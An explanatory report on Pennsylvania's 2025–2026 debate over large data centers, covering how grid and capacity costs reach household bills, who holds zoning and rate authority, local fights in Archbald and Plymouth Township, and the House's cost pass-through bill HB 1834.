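# Pennsylvania's data center bills and the demand for a three-year moratorium

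## Who decides on data centers in Pennsylvania and who pays for their power

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data, including for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025, Pennsylvanians have argued over how to treat the very large data centers that companies want to build in the state. In spring 2026, the state's House of Representatives passed bills that would require data centers to report their energy and water use and would bar utilities from charging other customers for costs that data centers cause. Organizers from 15 community groups wanted stronger measures. They called a march on the state capitol in Harrisburg on 22 April 2026 to demand a three-year moratorium, a legal halt to new data centers.

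The effect of either approach depends on who has authority over data centers and how electricity costs reach household bills. No single body approves or refuses a data center in Pennsylvania, and the state controls only part of the price of power.

### What a data center uses

Data centers already support online banking and cloud storage, but the PA Department of Community & Economic Development's *Data Center Toolkit* (2026), a state guide for local officials, attributes the current rush to AI. It cites a projection that worldwide demand for data center capacity will triple by 2030, with AI accounting for 70 percent of that demand.

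Data centers vary widely in size. The smallest, which serve nearby users, draw less than 1 megawatt (MW), according to Monroe County Planning Commission's *Data Center Planning Guide* (2026). Those that serve one organization or region draw 1 to 10 MW. The largest, called "hyperscale" data centers, draw 100 MW or more and sit on campuses of 100 to 1,000 acres. Most of the data centers newly proposed in Pennsylvania would draw between 100 and 1,000 MW.

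A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a site uses electricity. One megawatt used continuously for a month is about 730,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Rate Comparison Report* (2026), the average household used 708 kilowatt-hours a month in 2025 at PECO, the Philadelphia utility, and 941 at PPL Electric Utilities, which serves much of central and eastern Pennsylvania. At those rates, one megawatt equals the use of roughly 780 to 1,030 homes, and a 100 MW data center would use as much as 78,000 to 103,000 homes. A 1,000 MW campus running at full power all year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or about 6 percent of the state's 2025 electricity use. Actual use would be lower because a data center does not draw its maximum every hour.

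Water use is harder to predict. Many cooling systems use water to carry away the heat from servers. The Monroe County Planning Commission gives a range of 10,000 to 5 million gallons a day for hyperscale sites and says the amount depends heavily on the cooling technology. Neighbors can learn almost nothing about a project's water use from its size, so they need the developer's own figures.

### How a utility's spending reaches the bill

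An electric bill in Pennsylvania has three main parts: distribution (the local wires), transmission (the high-voltage lines) and generation (the electricity itself). In *Prepared Testimony of Stephen M. DeFrank*, DeFrank (2025), who chairs the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (PUC), explained to a state Senate committee how much control the PUC has over each. The PUC regulates utilities and approves their distribution rates. It rules on where transmission lines may go, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides what their owners may charge. The PUC has no authority over the price of generation.

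When a utility builds a local line or substation, it spends its own capital first and recovers the money from customers over many years. The PUC fixes the yearly amount with this formula:

*Revenue requirement = expenses + (rate of return × rate base)*

The rate base is the original cost of the equipment in service, less depreciation. The rate of return is what the PUC allows the utility to earn for its lenders and shareholders. Expenses include wages, taxes and each year's depreciation. A hypothetical substation that costs $100 million and lasts 40 years, with an allowed return of 8 percent, would add $2.5 million in depreciation and about $8 million in return in its first year. The utility could therefore collect about $10.5 million more from its customers that year, not counting maintenance and taxes.

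The new amount enters rates through a rate case, which the utility can file when it chooses. The state's consumer advocate and small business advocate often intervene. An administrative law judge takes evidence, hears from members of the public, and recommends a decision, which the commissioners ratify or amend. They have nine months, and the law requires the resulting rates to be "just and reasonable". The utility then publishes a new tariff, the document that lists its rates and terms. Between rate cases, it can also adjust bills through riders, which are surcharges for particular costs that the PUC has approved in advance. DeFrank reported that one rider, for repairing and replacing local equipment, brought the major electric utilities $127 million in 2023.

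The formula does not determine which customers pay. The data center that needed the substation can cover its full cost, or the utility can spread the cost over all ratepayers (anyone who pays a regulated utility's rates), so that each household pays a share. The House set out to ban this second approach, called cost pass-through. A substation also stays in the rate base for decades, so if the data center closes or never reaches its planned size, other customers may have to pay off the remainder. The PA Department of Community & Economic Development therefore advises municipalities to ask developers how they and the utility will divide the cost of grid upgrades, and what protects ratepayers if the developer ends its contract early.

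### The second route: wholesale prices

Pennsylvania utilities used to generate and deliver power as one regulated service. A 1990s restructuring law separated the two, and the state now relies on a competitive wholesale market. PJM Interconnection (PJM) runs that market and the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia, under FERC's supervision.

Households that have not picked their own supplier get "default service" from their utility, which buys the power and passes on the cost without markup. The PUC oversees how the utility buys power but has no direct control over the market price. Customers who have chosen a supplier pay the price in their contract and are exposed to market prices when it expires. The PUC estimates that generation makes up roughly half or more of many residential bills (Gonzalez, *Public Utility Commission Encourages Consumers to Prepare for Rising Electric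 Costs*, 2026). That portion has been growing. Default supply rates rose at 10 of 11 utilities on 1 December 2026, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Double-digit electricity price increases hit Pennsylvania* (2026).

Data centers push up this price by using energy day to day and by increasing the amount of capacity that PJM has to buy. Capacity is a commitment by a power plant's owner that the plant will be available when needed. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction in which generators offer capacity. Because the auction relies on a forecast, a planned data center can raise the price before it starts operating.

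In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its capacity auction for 2028/2029 cleared at $325 per megawatt per day, the maximum FERC allowed. PJM was still 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. At that price, the capacity it bought costs $16.4 billion for the year, but customers as a group will pay less because some buyers own power plants or have separate contracts. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers.

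A data center's location matters much less for wholesale power prices than for substation costs. The PA Department of Community & Economic Development tells municipalities that the effect on power costs will likely be the same if a project goes to a neighboring town, or to another state on the same grid, and that only the jobs and tax revenue move. The department has an interest in making this argument because its job is to attract investment, but the July auction supports it for capacity, since one price applied across PJM's whole territory. A Pennsylvania law on who pays for substations therefore does not address wholesale prices, and a halt in Pennsylvania alone would relieve them only to the extent that projects did not move elsewhere in the region.

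Data center demand could also make the grid less reliable. In a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics compared several scenarios for the PJM grid. The planning standard allows one day with a supply shortage in ten years. With no new data centers, the grid met that standard through 2030. Under PJM's demand forecast, it missed the standard every year from 2027, and by 2030 the expected rate of shortages was nearly six times the limit.

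Pennsylvania has some influence over PJM. The price cap came out of talks with the governors of all 13 states. A cap limits what customers pay for scarce capacity, but it does not add power plants.

### Who decides what

A developer has to deal with most of the bodies below, and each can consider only its own part of the project.

| Body | What it decides | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality | Zoning, land development plans, building permits, noise and lighting limits | Electricity rates; whether to exclude a lawful land use altogether |
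| Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) | Permits and rules on air emissions, stormwater and site cleanup; water use reporting | Zoning |
| PUC | Distribution rates, utility service, the siting of transmission lines | Transmission charges and wholesale prices |
| PJM and FERC | Wholesale market rules, the regional grid, transmission charges | Local distribution rates; zoning |
| Legislature and governor | State taxes, and the statutes that give municipalities, DEP and the PUC their powers | Wholesale prices |

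Residents have the most direct say through zoning, which is also where state law most visibly limits local officials. Cummins explains in *PA Moves to Restrict Data Centers in Push to Balance Growth* that Pennsylvania municipalities have only the land use powers the legislature grants them. Most of those powers come from the Municipalities Planning Code of 1968. A municipality can use the code to allow data centers "by right" in a given district, so any project that meets the general standards is approved. It can also make them a conditional use, so that elected officials review each project and attach conditions, or a special exception, which a zoning hearing board reviews against a fixed list of extra standards.

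A municipality may not keep data centers out. Pennsylvania courts have held since the 1960s that a zoning ordinance must allow every lawful use of land somewhere, and they can strike down an ordinance that doesn't as exclusionary. Moosic Borough's *Purpose of Municipal Zoning* (2026) distinguishes total exclusion, where the ordinance bans a use or makes no provision for it, from partial exclusion, where the ordinance permits the use but leaves too little suitable land for it. A township would risk a claim of partial exclusion if it allowed data centers only on a steep, flood-prone lot, or if its setbacks and buffers together left no practical site.

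Moosic Borough treats the "fair share" doctrine as part of partial exclusion, and says a municipality must set aside enough land for its portion of the demand that planners foresee. The PA Department of Community & Economic Development uses the phrase more loosely, for the whole rule that a municipality cannot shut out a lawful use. It is hard to determine how much land counts as a fair share of data centers, because the demand comes from national companies and one campus can cover 1,000 acres.

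A developer who wins an exclusionary zoning case may get permission to build the project where it was proposed, so a municipality that refused to plan for data centers can lose its say over the site. Cummins describes this problem in Hampden Township, Cumberland County, where commissioners voted 5–0 against a draft ordinance that would have allowed data centers in industrial and office park districts. Residents had objected to the noise, the water use and a buffer of only 200 feet from homes. If the township's existing code doesn't provide for data centers anywhere, rejecting the ordinance left it more open to a challenge.

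*Putting Data Center Development in its Place*, a guide from the environmental advocacy group PennFuture, warns municipalities that restrictions written after a proposal arrives come too late. The Pennsylvania House Democrats identify only one tool in the code for a municipality that needs more time, the municipal curative amendment. To use it, local officials must formally declare their own zoning ordinance invalid, and a developer can still block them in some cases. Simply pausing applications is legally doubtful. Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance* page says the county cannot delay development and cites a state Supreme Court ruling on moratoriums. The legislature can, however, amend the code.

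### The sales tax exemption

The legislature has so far used its tax power to attract data centers. The state used to refund the sales and use tax that their owners paid on equipment. Act 25 of 2021 replaced the refund with an exemption starting 1 January 2022, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Revenue's *Computer Data Center Equipment Program* page. Once the department certifies a data center, its owner, operator or qualified tenants can buy equipment for it without paying the tax.

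Certification generally requires that within four years a project reach $75 million in investment and 25 jobs in a smaller county, or $100 million and 45 jobs in a larger one, according to *Are Data Centers Manufacturers Under Pennsylvania Tax Law*, a guide from the law firm MPL Law. After the fourth year, the project's annual payroll must total at least $1 million. The exemption covers equipment such as routers and storage systems but not office laptops, and owners still pay property tax, according to the fact-checking service Gigafact (2026).

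The PA Department of Community & Economic Development describes a typical 250,000-square-foot data center with $600 million of equipment and 50 workers, who together earn about $3.9 million a year. At the state's 6 percent sales tax, the exemption would save the owner $36 million if all of that equipment qualified. Owners also replace about $300 million of equipment every five years, and the exemption would save them another $18 million each time.

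The tax exemption's statewide cost was small at first and is climbing fast. Gigafact puts the revenue lost since 2024 at $155.9 million, with $1.74 billion more to come by 2031. *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa* (Huangpu and Caruso, 2026) gives a similar estimate of about $2 billion by mid-2031, based on state budget documents, and notes that some lawmakers want repeal. By the 2030–31 budget year, the exemption would cost more than $517 million annually, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor’s Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*. Supporters answer that the exemption brings in projects that pay other taxes, and they can point to Amazon's $20 billion commitment of June 2025, though it is hard to know how much of that Amazon would have spent in Pennsylvania anyway.

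### How a bill becomes law

Later data center bills had to follow the same route as the exemption. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *PA H 952, Enacted* (2022) records that a member introduced House Bill 952 on 17 March 2021 and that it went to the House Finance Committee. The committee amended it and sent it back on 20 April, when the House gave it the first of three required readings. After the second, on 5 May, it went to the Appropriations Committee, which examines what a bill will cost. A bill then needs a third reading and a final vote in the House before the Senate repeats the process. Both chambers must agree on identical text before the governor can sign or veto it. Committee chairs and majority leaders largely control whether a bill moves, so a bill can fail without anyone voting against it.

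Pennsylvania's legislature works in two-year sessions. A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of a session lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again in the next one. The 2025–26 session ended on 30 November 2026.

Control of the legislature was split throughout that session. According to Ballotpedia's *2026 Pennsylvania legislative session*, the 2024 election gave Democrats a 102–101 majority in the House and Republicans a 28–22 majority in the Senate, which had narrowed to 27–23 by March 2026. The governor, Josh Shapiro, is a Democrat. House Democrats could therefore pass a bill with little or no Republican support, but in the Senate it needed 26 votes, at least three of them Republican, and Joe Pittman, the Republican majority leader, had to be willing to schedule it. Opponents of data centers could not bypass the Senate, because Pennsylvania does not let citizens put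 proposed state laws on the ballot.

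## From welcome to opposition, mid-2025 to March 2026

### Amazon's commitment and the Pittsburgh summit

On 9 June 2025 Governor Shapiro announced that Amazon planned to spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in Pennsylvania, the largest private investment in the state's history. The first two would be in Salem Township, Luzerne County, and Falls Township, Bucks County. Officials promised at least 1,250 high-tech jobs and thousands more in construction in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Josh Shapiro Announces Amazon Plans to Invest $20 Billion in Pennsylvania*. Shapiro said the state was "all in on AI", according to City & State PA's *Gov. Josh Shapiro’s new data center standards reflect new reality*.

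The Salem campus, which Amazon was building beside a nuclear power plant, already had critics. *Amazon’s $20 billion bet on new Pennsylvania data centers is sparking concern* (Levy, 2025) reported that the arrangement to connect the campus to the plant had drawn federal scrutiny. But the state's leading politicians of both parties wanted more such projects. On 15 July, Republican U.S. Senator Dave McCormick hosted an energy and AI summit at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where companies announced more than $90 billion in investments. President Trump attended, and Shapiro sat on a panel with McCormick and the head of Amazon's cloud business.

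Much of the $90 billion was for power rather than data centers. *McCormick and Trump tout $90 billion for Pa. in AI development* (Hall, 2025) listed $3 billion from Google and the investment firm Brookfield for two old hydroelectric dams, and $3.4 billion from Constellation Energy to raise a nuclear plant's output. Some of the plans predated the summit. McCormick told Hall that he had offered companies a national stage and asked them to "accelerate and finish" their projects. Shapiro, a little more guarded, promised fast permits but said he would hold companies to their commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dave McCormick, Donald Trump announce billions in AI and energy investments* (2025) quoted him on the need to get from "a press release" to actual jobs.

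Some legislators wanted to speed up construction. Senate Bill 991, which went to committee on 5 September 2025, would have had DEP choose at least 15 preapproved sites. A developer who paid a $10,000 fee would get permission to start preparing a site within three days, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A House bill to protect ratepayers from data center costs had gone to committee the day before.

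### How many data centers

Counts of Pennsylvania's active data centers differ by a factor of more than two. The highest, 101, comes from a map cited in a January 2026 report on AI by the Joint State Government Commission, the legislature's research agency, according to Route Fifty's *PA House lawmakers approve data center regulation bill*. In March, *Pennsylvania’s data center boom, by the numbers* (Huangpu, 2026) gave 52 active and 53 proposed, based on Track Data Centers, a map made by Scranton native Emilia Doda. The same month, Ramanan and Morgan (2026) gave at least 40 active and more than 50 proposed. PennFuture wrote that more than 20 of the proposals were hyperscale. The number of proposals kept growing, and by summer the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania put it at 81.

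Differing definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. A map that includes single companies' small server sites will show far more active data centers than one that leaves them out. A campus can count once or once per building, which matters a great deal in Archbald, a Lackawanna County borough where developers have proposed six campuses with 51 buildings in total. Trackers also have to decide whether to start counting a project when a developer buys land, asks for rezoning or files an application, and when to stop counting it.

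Electrical capacity is a better measure of what the proposals would change. The Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Pennsylvania Energy, Manufacturing, and Data Center Development* put operating capacity at about 182 MW at the start of 2026, counting hyperscale sites and those that rent space to several companies. Another 49 MW was under construction. Companies had announced more than 7,196 MW through 2036, about 40 times the operating capacity. If the 52 sites on Doda's map account for all 182 MW, they average 3.5 MW each. Few Pennsylvanians had therefore lived next to a data center close to the size of those developers were now proposing.

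### Archbald

Archbald has more proposed data centers than any other municipality in the state. The mostly residential borough has about 7,500 people in 17 square miles and still has scars from coal mining, according to WVIA News (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Six AI data centers proposed for a small town of 7,000* reports that the six campuses would cover about 14 percent of the borough's land, and that each building would be about the size of a Walmart Supercenter. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that one campus would use more power than the region's largest power plant can produce.

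For some residents, the projects meant losing their homes. Antoinette Merrifield had lived for almost 30 years in the Valley View Estates trailer park, on the borough line. In October 2024 a developer agreed to buy the land for a campus called Project Gravity, according to DeSmog's *Data Centers Are Poised to Engulf a Pennsylvania Town* (2026). The Pennsylvania DEP's *Northeast Regional Office* page describes seven two-story buildings there, each with a 135,000-square-foot footprint.

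The borough council had approved zoning changes that allowed data centers, and four of its seven members resigned as the dispute went on. Developers then needed conditional use permits for particular campuses. On 28 January 2026 the council opened a hearing on one of them, Wildcat Ridge, and hundreds of people came. Kyle Mullins, a Democratic state representative, and two county officials spoke against the project. One of the officials, Commissioner Bill Gaughan, called for a statewide moratorium on all data centers, according to Audacy's *Hundreds of people turn out for hearing on Archbald Data Center proposal*. WVIA News (2026) reported that the developer's lawyer planned to call five witnesses to show that the campus met the borough's zoning laws, and that after two hours the council had heard only from the first.

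Two months later, on 27 March, the council voted 5–0 against permitting Project Scott, an 18-building campus planned for land next to a borough park. More than 200 residents stood and cheered, according to WVIA News (2026), but the other five proposals remained.

A refusal can also be appealed. In November 2025 the supervisors of Hazle Township, in Luzerne County, rejected a 15-building campus called Project Hazelnut, and that decision was in court by spring, City & State PA's *Power plays* (2026) reported. Opponents had a stronger position when a developer needed a zoning change. On 10 February 2026, Montour County's commissioners rejected Talen Energy's request to rezone about 800 acres of farmland for a data center, according to the Bucks County Beacon.

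### Plymouth Township

Developers and officials often suggest old industrial land for data centers, and some legislators have wanted to confine them to it. But Conshohocken-area residents opposed a data center proposed for such a site in Plymouth Township, Montgomery County. The developer Brian O'Neill proposed a 2-million-square-foot data center in ten existing buildings of a Cleveland-Cliffs steel mill, which had closed in 2025 and laid off more than 100 workers. The 66-acre site lies along the Schuylkill River, less than a mile from downtown Conshohocken. O'Neill estimated that the project would bring in $21 million a year in taxes, but it wasn't clear who would operate it, according to WHYY's *Conshohocken-area residents push back against proposed data center*.

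Neighbors organized within days, objecting to the project's likely effects on the environment and their energy bills. The project needed a special exception from the zoning hearing board, and the township's planning board voted 4–0 against recommending one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Main Line developer is planning an AI data center outside Conshohocken* (2025).

On 17 November hundreds of people packed the room where the zoning board was due to hear the case. O'Neill's attorney asked to move the hearing to December. A lawyer for Cleveland-Cliffs, which still owned the mill, replied that O'Neill had no legal standing to ask, and O'Neill had to withdraw the application, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The residents got the result they wanted, but for a procedural reason, and O'Neill submitted a similar plan six months later.

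When the zoning board finally began hearing evidence, in August 2026, the crowd shouted and booed. Part of the dispute was whether a data center counts as manufacturing. WHYY's *Plymouth Township, Conshohocken-area residents shout, boo, as hearing for data center begins* quotes one opponent who called it "essentially a power plant". If a township's code was written before anyone planned for data centers, approval of a project this size can depend on which older category it fits.

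Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer with the environmental group Food & Water Watch, told City & State PA that she had not seen such turnout in ten years of organizing. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, answered that local leaders should decide what suits their communities and that data centers "strive to be that best fit". The hearings also influenced state lawmakers. Mullins later sponsored the House's bill on energy and water reporting. His Lackawanna County colleague Kyle Donahue sponsored the bill for a model ordinance and told PhillyVoice that he started on it after a heated zoning hearing in his district (*As data centers spread in Pa., lawmakers are proposing guardrails*, 2026).

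### What data centers have done to electricity prices

Rising electric bills gave residents who lived far from any proposed site a different reason to object. The sharpest change came in PJM's July 2024 capacity auction, when the price for most of the region rose ninefold, from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM’s Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025). The price then stayed high, according to figures in the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026).

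PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates data centers' share of each auction's cost by comparing the actual cost with what it would have been without their existing and forecast demand. The results below come from Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025) for the first two auctions and from Utility Dive for the other two.

| Auction | Year supplied, from 1 June | Price per megawatt per day | Share of cost the monitor attributes to data centers |
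|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/2026 | $269.92 | About two-thirds |
| July 2025 | 2026/2027 | $329.17 | 45% ($7.3 billion) |
| December 2025 | 2027/2028 | $333.44 | 40% ($6.5 billion) |
| July 2026 | 2028/2029 | $325.00 | 38% ($6.3 billion) |

The falling share does not mean that data centers are straining the grid less. Shapiro's agreement with PJM capped the price from the July 2025 auction on, so additional demand could no longer raise it much. The monitor estimated that the December auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap. The strain appeared instead in the capacity PJM secured, which fell about 210 MW short of its target in July 2025 and about 6,520 MW short that December, according to Utility Dive.

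About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion December cost was for data centers that did not exist yet but might be running by the year starting June 2027. If companies cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. The monitor questioned the meaning of an auction based on such uncertain forecasts, and PJM has been vetting large projects more strictly before it counts them.

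The July 2024 price began to reach Pennsylvania households on 1 June 2025. Default supply rates at the major utilities rose by 5 to 16 percent, according to the Pennsylvania PUC's *As Electric Prices Are Rising* (2025). PA Environment Digest's *PPL Residential Electric Price To Compare To Increase To 12.491 Cents/kWh* (2025) reported that PPL's rate rose from 10.771 to 12.491 cents per kilowatt-hour. That added about $16 to the monthly bill of a household with average use.

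Rates rose again that December at nine of the 11 regulated utilities and fell at two small ones, according to the Pennsylvania PUC's *PUC Alerts Consumers of December 1 Electric Price Changes* (2025). The largest increase was 10.6 percent, at Duquesne Light in Pittsburgh. Rates rose at all 11 in June 2026, according to the PUC's *PUC Alerts Consumers to June 1 Electric Price Changes* (2026). By then PPL's rate was 22 percent higher than in early 2025. The Kleinman Center reported that the state's average electric bill had risen 20.6 percent since 2024 and that a record 387,000 households faced utility shutoffs in 2025.

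### Other reasons bills are rising

Data centers did not cause all of this. PPL blamed its June 2025 increase on the retirement of old power plants and a shortage of new ones, and the PUC pointed to natural gas prices as well as capacity costs. At a House hearing in January 2026, DeFrank, the PUC's chair, cited growing demand, but also inflation, supply chain problems and the difficulty of building power plants in the state. He also said that transmission costs had risen from $3.50 per megawatt-hour in 2001 to $17.70 in 2024, according to The Allegheny Front's *Pa. officials urge lawmakers to tax data centers, offset home energy spikes* (2026). That increase adds about $13 a month to the bill of a household with PPL's average use, and nearly all of it came before the current rush to build data centers. Local distribution is getting more expensive too. In 2025 PPL asked for $356.3 million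 more a year in distribution rates, according to the Pennsylvania PUC's *Consumer Alert* (2025).

Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, $23.5 billion more than the year before. Annual capacity costs rose from $2.2 billion to nearly $15 billion, but only from June, so they accounted for roughly $7 billion of the increase, or less than a third. The monitor argues that data centers also raise energy and transmission prices, though its percentages cover only capacity.

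Those percentages also don't show that data centers were the only cause of the price increase, or that limiting them is the only remedy. Prices jumped because demand grew while supply did not. Prices would have stayed down without the data centers, but adding enough power plants might also have kept them down, and the same method could then attribute much of the increase to the missing plants. The estimate is still good evidence that capacity would have cost far less without data centers.

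Legislators at the January hearing disagreed mainly about the remedy. Darryl Lawrence, the state's consumer advocate, told them that data centers were already raising prices and "must pay their own way". Martin Causer, a Republican representative, wanted policies to increase energy production and worried that a tax on data centers would send them to other states.

Pennsylvania's own data centers could have caused very little of the increase so far. Their 182 MW is about 0.1% of the 156,000 MW PJM forecast for its 2026 summer peak. Pennsylvanians were paying mostly for data centers elsewhere in the region and for ones not yet built. That helps explain the anger over bills, but it also means that stopping construction in Pennsylvania would not undo the increases people are already paying.

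### Public opinion and PennFuture's call for a pause

In late 2025 Pennsylvanians were still divided. An Emerson College Polling survey found 38 percent in favor of data centers in the state and 35 percent against. Asked about a data center in or near their own community, 42 percent were opposed and 34 percent in favor.

Quinnipiac University's *Would Josh Shapiro Make a Good President?* (2026) found much stronger opposition. Its pollsters interviewed 836 registered voters by telephone from 19 to 23 February 2026 and asked whether they would support or oppose building an AI data center in their community. Sixty-eight percent opposed it, 20 percent supported it and 12 percent gave no opinion. The margin of error was 4.7 points. Democrats opposed it by 81 to 12 percent and Republicans by 53 to 28 percent. Seventy-five percent of women were opposed, compared with 61 percent of men.

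The 42 percent opposition in Emerson's poll and the 68 percent in Quinnipiac's a few months later are not directly comparable, because Emerson's respondents could choose to be neutral, and 24 percent were neutral or had no opinion. Quinnipiac also asked only about the respondent's own community, so its result is weak evidence of how many voters wanted a statewide halt. When Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated the question in July, 74 percent were opposed, an increase just within the combined margin of error of its two polls.

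The poll was awkward for both Shapiro and his likely Republican opponent for governor, state treasurer Stacy Garrity, because both had welcomed data centers. Shapiro had already begun to shift. In his budget address on 3 February, he said the state had to be selective about projects and set out the GRID conditions developers would have to meet to get the state's full support.

Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and by February more than 250 organizations had joined the call, including 17 from Pennsylvania. PennFuture had testified before the legislature and drafted bills and amendments, and on 18 March it too called for a moratorium, in its case statewide, adding that it did not do so lightly (PennFuture, 2026).

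PennFuture's moratorium would last until state law met four conditions. The law would have to protect natural resources and the right to clean air and pure water under Pennsylvania's constitution. It would also have to keep existing utility customers from subsidizing data centers, require data centers to show that they had secured enough power before connecting to the grid, and promote new clean energy that made the grid more reliable and lowered costs.

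PennFuture's demand differed from the three-year halt that Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator, had proposed in February. It set no end date, so the pause could end within months if legislators acted quickly, or outlast Muth's three years if they did not. The group said it doubted that a divided state government could pass such policies in time, but a statewide moratorium would have to pass the same two chambers.

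## The bill against passing data center costs to other customers, passed by the House in March 2026

On 24 March 2026, six days after PennFuture called for a moratorium, the House passed House Bill 1834 by 104–95. PennFuture supported the bill, which would make data centers pay the costs of connecting them to the grid, one of the group's four conditions for ending a moratorium. The bill's sponsor, Robert Matzie, a Democrat from Beaver County, said he had started from the premise that "nobody's electric bill should go up one cent" because of a data center, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania lawmakers make their first move to regulate data centers* (2026). A state law cannot fully achieve that, but the bill went further than anything Pennsylvania had at the time.

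### What the bill would require

The bill would apply to commercial data centers with a peak demand of 25 MW or more. BillTrack50's *PA HB1834* shows this threshold in the original text, and MyChesCo's *Will Data Centers Raise Your Electric Bill?* gave the same figure when the House passed the bill. The threshold would cover nearly all the large campuses that developers were proposing, but would probably exclude most of the state's existing data centers.

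The PUC would have to work out much of the detail in regulations that bind every utility. Breathe Project's *House Energy Committee Hearing on Data Center Regulation Bill* lists the subjects the original bill assigned to the PUC, including deposits, payments for construction, contract lengths, exit fees and curtailment. It also lists measures against evading the size threshold. Without them, a developer could avoid the rules by splitting a 100 MW campus into five 20 MW customers.

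The bill's central provision would bar utilities from recovering costs attributable to a data center from their other customers. The data center would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades, transmission and reliability measures it needs, according to PA Environment Daily's *PA House Passes Bill To Authorize Public Utility Commission To Regulate A.I* (2026). When a customer pays for a new substation, the utility spends none of its own capital and adds nothing to its rate base, so other customers don't pay for depreciation or a return on the substation.

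Data centers would also have to provide financial security, such as a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not). Klehr's *State House Approves Commonwealth's First Major Data Center Regulatory Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a minimum contract that would commit the data center to a period of service, a ramp schedule that would set how fast its demand must grow, and an exit fee for leaving early. Utilities would file their data center contracts with the PUC for review.

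In a power shortage, data centers would have to cut their use of grid power or run on their own backup supply, according to WHYY's *Pa. data centers*. Klehr adds that they would have to do so before households or small businesses lost service. Backup generators could then pollute for more hours, so the bill would also set standards for them. Patrick McDonnell, PennFuture's president, wanted to be sure companies would run the generators only in real emergencies, according to PennFuture's *Data Center Legislation Tracker*.

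The bill would also require data centers to pay into the Low-Income Home Energy Assistance Program (LIHEAP), which helps about 300,000 Pennsylvania households with heating in a typical year. The state would use some of the money to start a summer cooling program. The original bill set the payment at $250,000 to $500,000 a year for each data center, depending on its peak demand. If 20 data centers each paid the maximum, the state would collect $10 million a year, or about $33 for each household now in the program.

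### Illustration: a developer withdraws

Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a substation and lines to connect a developer's planned 300 MW campus. The developer then cancels before using any power, and no other customer needs the equipment. The figures are hypothetical, but the Data Center Coalition (2025), the industry's trade association, gave the PUC a similar example of how demand can arrive, in which a 300 MW campus starts up in under two years.

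Without a deposit or an exit fee, the utility would ask the PUC to let it recover the $60 million from its remaining customers. If the PUC agreed, and the equipment had a 40-year life and the utility earned an 8 percent return, customers would pay $1.5 million in depreciation and $4.8 million in return in the first year. The return would shrink as the equipment depreciated, but customers would pay about $158 million over the 40 years.

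A deposit or exit fee would reduce the amount left to recover:

| Terms of the contract | Developer pays | Unpaid cost of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit or exit fee | $0 | $60 million |
| $20 million deposit, no exit fee | $20 million | $40 million |
| $20 million deposit and $40 million exit fee; developer can pay | $60 million | $0 |
| $20 million deposit and $40 million exit fee; developer is bankrupt | $20 million | $40 million |
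| $60 million deposit | $60 million | $0 |

An exit fee protects other customers only to the extent that the developer can pay it. A deposit that covers the whole cost is safer because the utility already holds the money.

The ban on passing costs to other customers would matter most when the deposit didn't cover the costs of a canceled project. The utility can now ask to add the missing $40 million to other customers' bills. Under the bill, if the PUC treated the canceled project's costs as attributable to a data center, the utility's shareholders would take the loss instead. Utilities would then have a strong reason to demand full deposits.

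### The clean energy share

The bill would require at least 10 percent of a data center's electricity to come from clean sources in 2027, 14.5 percent in 2030 and 32 percent in 2035. A 300 MW campus that averaged 80 percent of its maximum load would use about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year (300 × 8,760 hours × 0.8).

| Year | Required share | Clean energy needed | Electricity from any source |
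|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 210,000 MWh | 1,892,000 MWh |
| 2030 | 14.5% | 305,000 MWh | 1,798,000 MWh |
| 2035 | 32% | 673,000 MWh | 1,430,000 MWh |

The 2027 requirement equals the output of a 24 MW plant running around the clock, and the 2035 requirement equals that of a 77 MW plant. Even in 2035, the campus could get more than two-thirds of its electricity from natural gas.

The energy would have to come from new "clean firm" sources in Pennsylvania, which produce low emissions and deliver power reliably. These include solar or wind paired with storage, nuclear, enhanced geothermal and clean hydrogen, according to PA Environment Daily. A data center that did not buy enough could instead pay into a state fund for energy projects. If paying cost less than buying new clean power, companies would pay, and less would be built than if they met the percentages. Many would probably have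 had to pay at first, since a law passed in 2026 would have left little time to build plants for 2027.

Matzie's original bill had set the share at 25 percent from the start, drawn from solar, wind, biomass and hydroelectric power, but had not emphasized new plants. When a committee added nuclear power in February, PennFuture opposed the change. Nuclear plants already supplied about a third of the state's electricity, so data centers might have met the requirement with that power and used gas for the rest. The final version also allowed nuclear power, but its focus on new sources largely answered PennFuture's objection, since a 10 percent share from new supply can help the grid more than 25 percent from power that other customers were already using.

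### From introduction to passage

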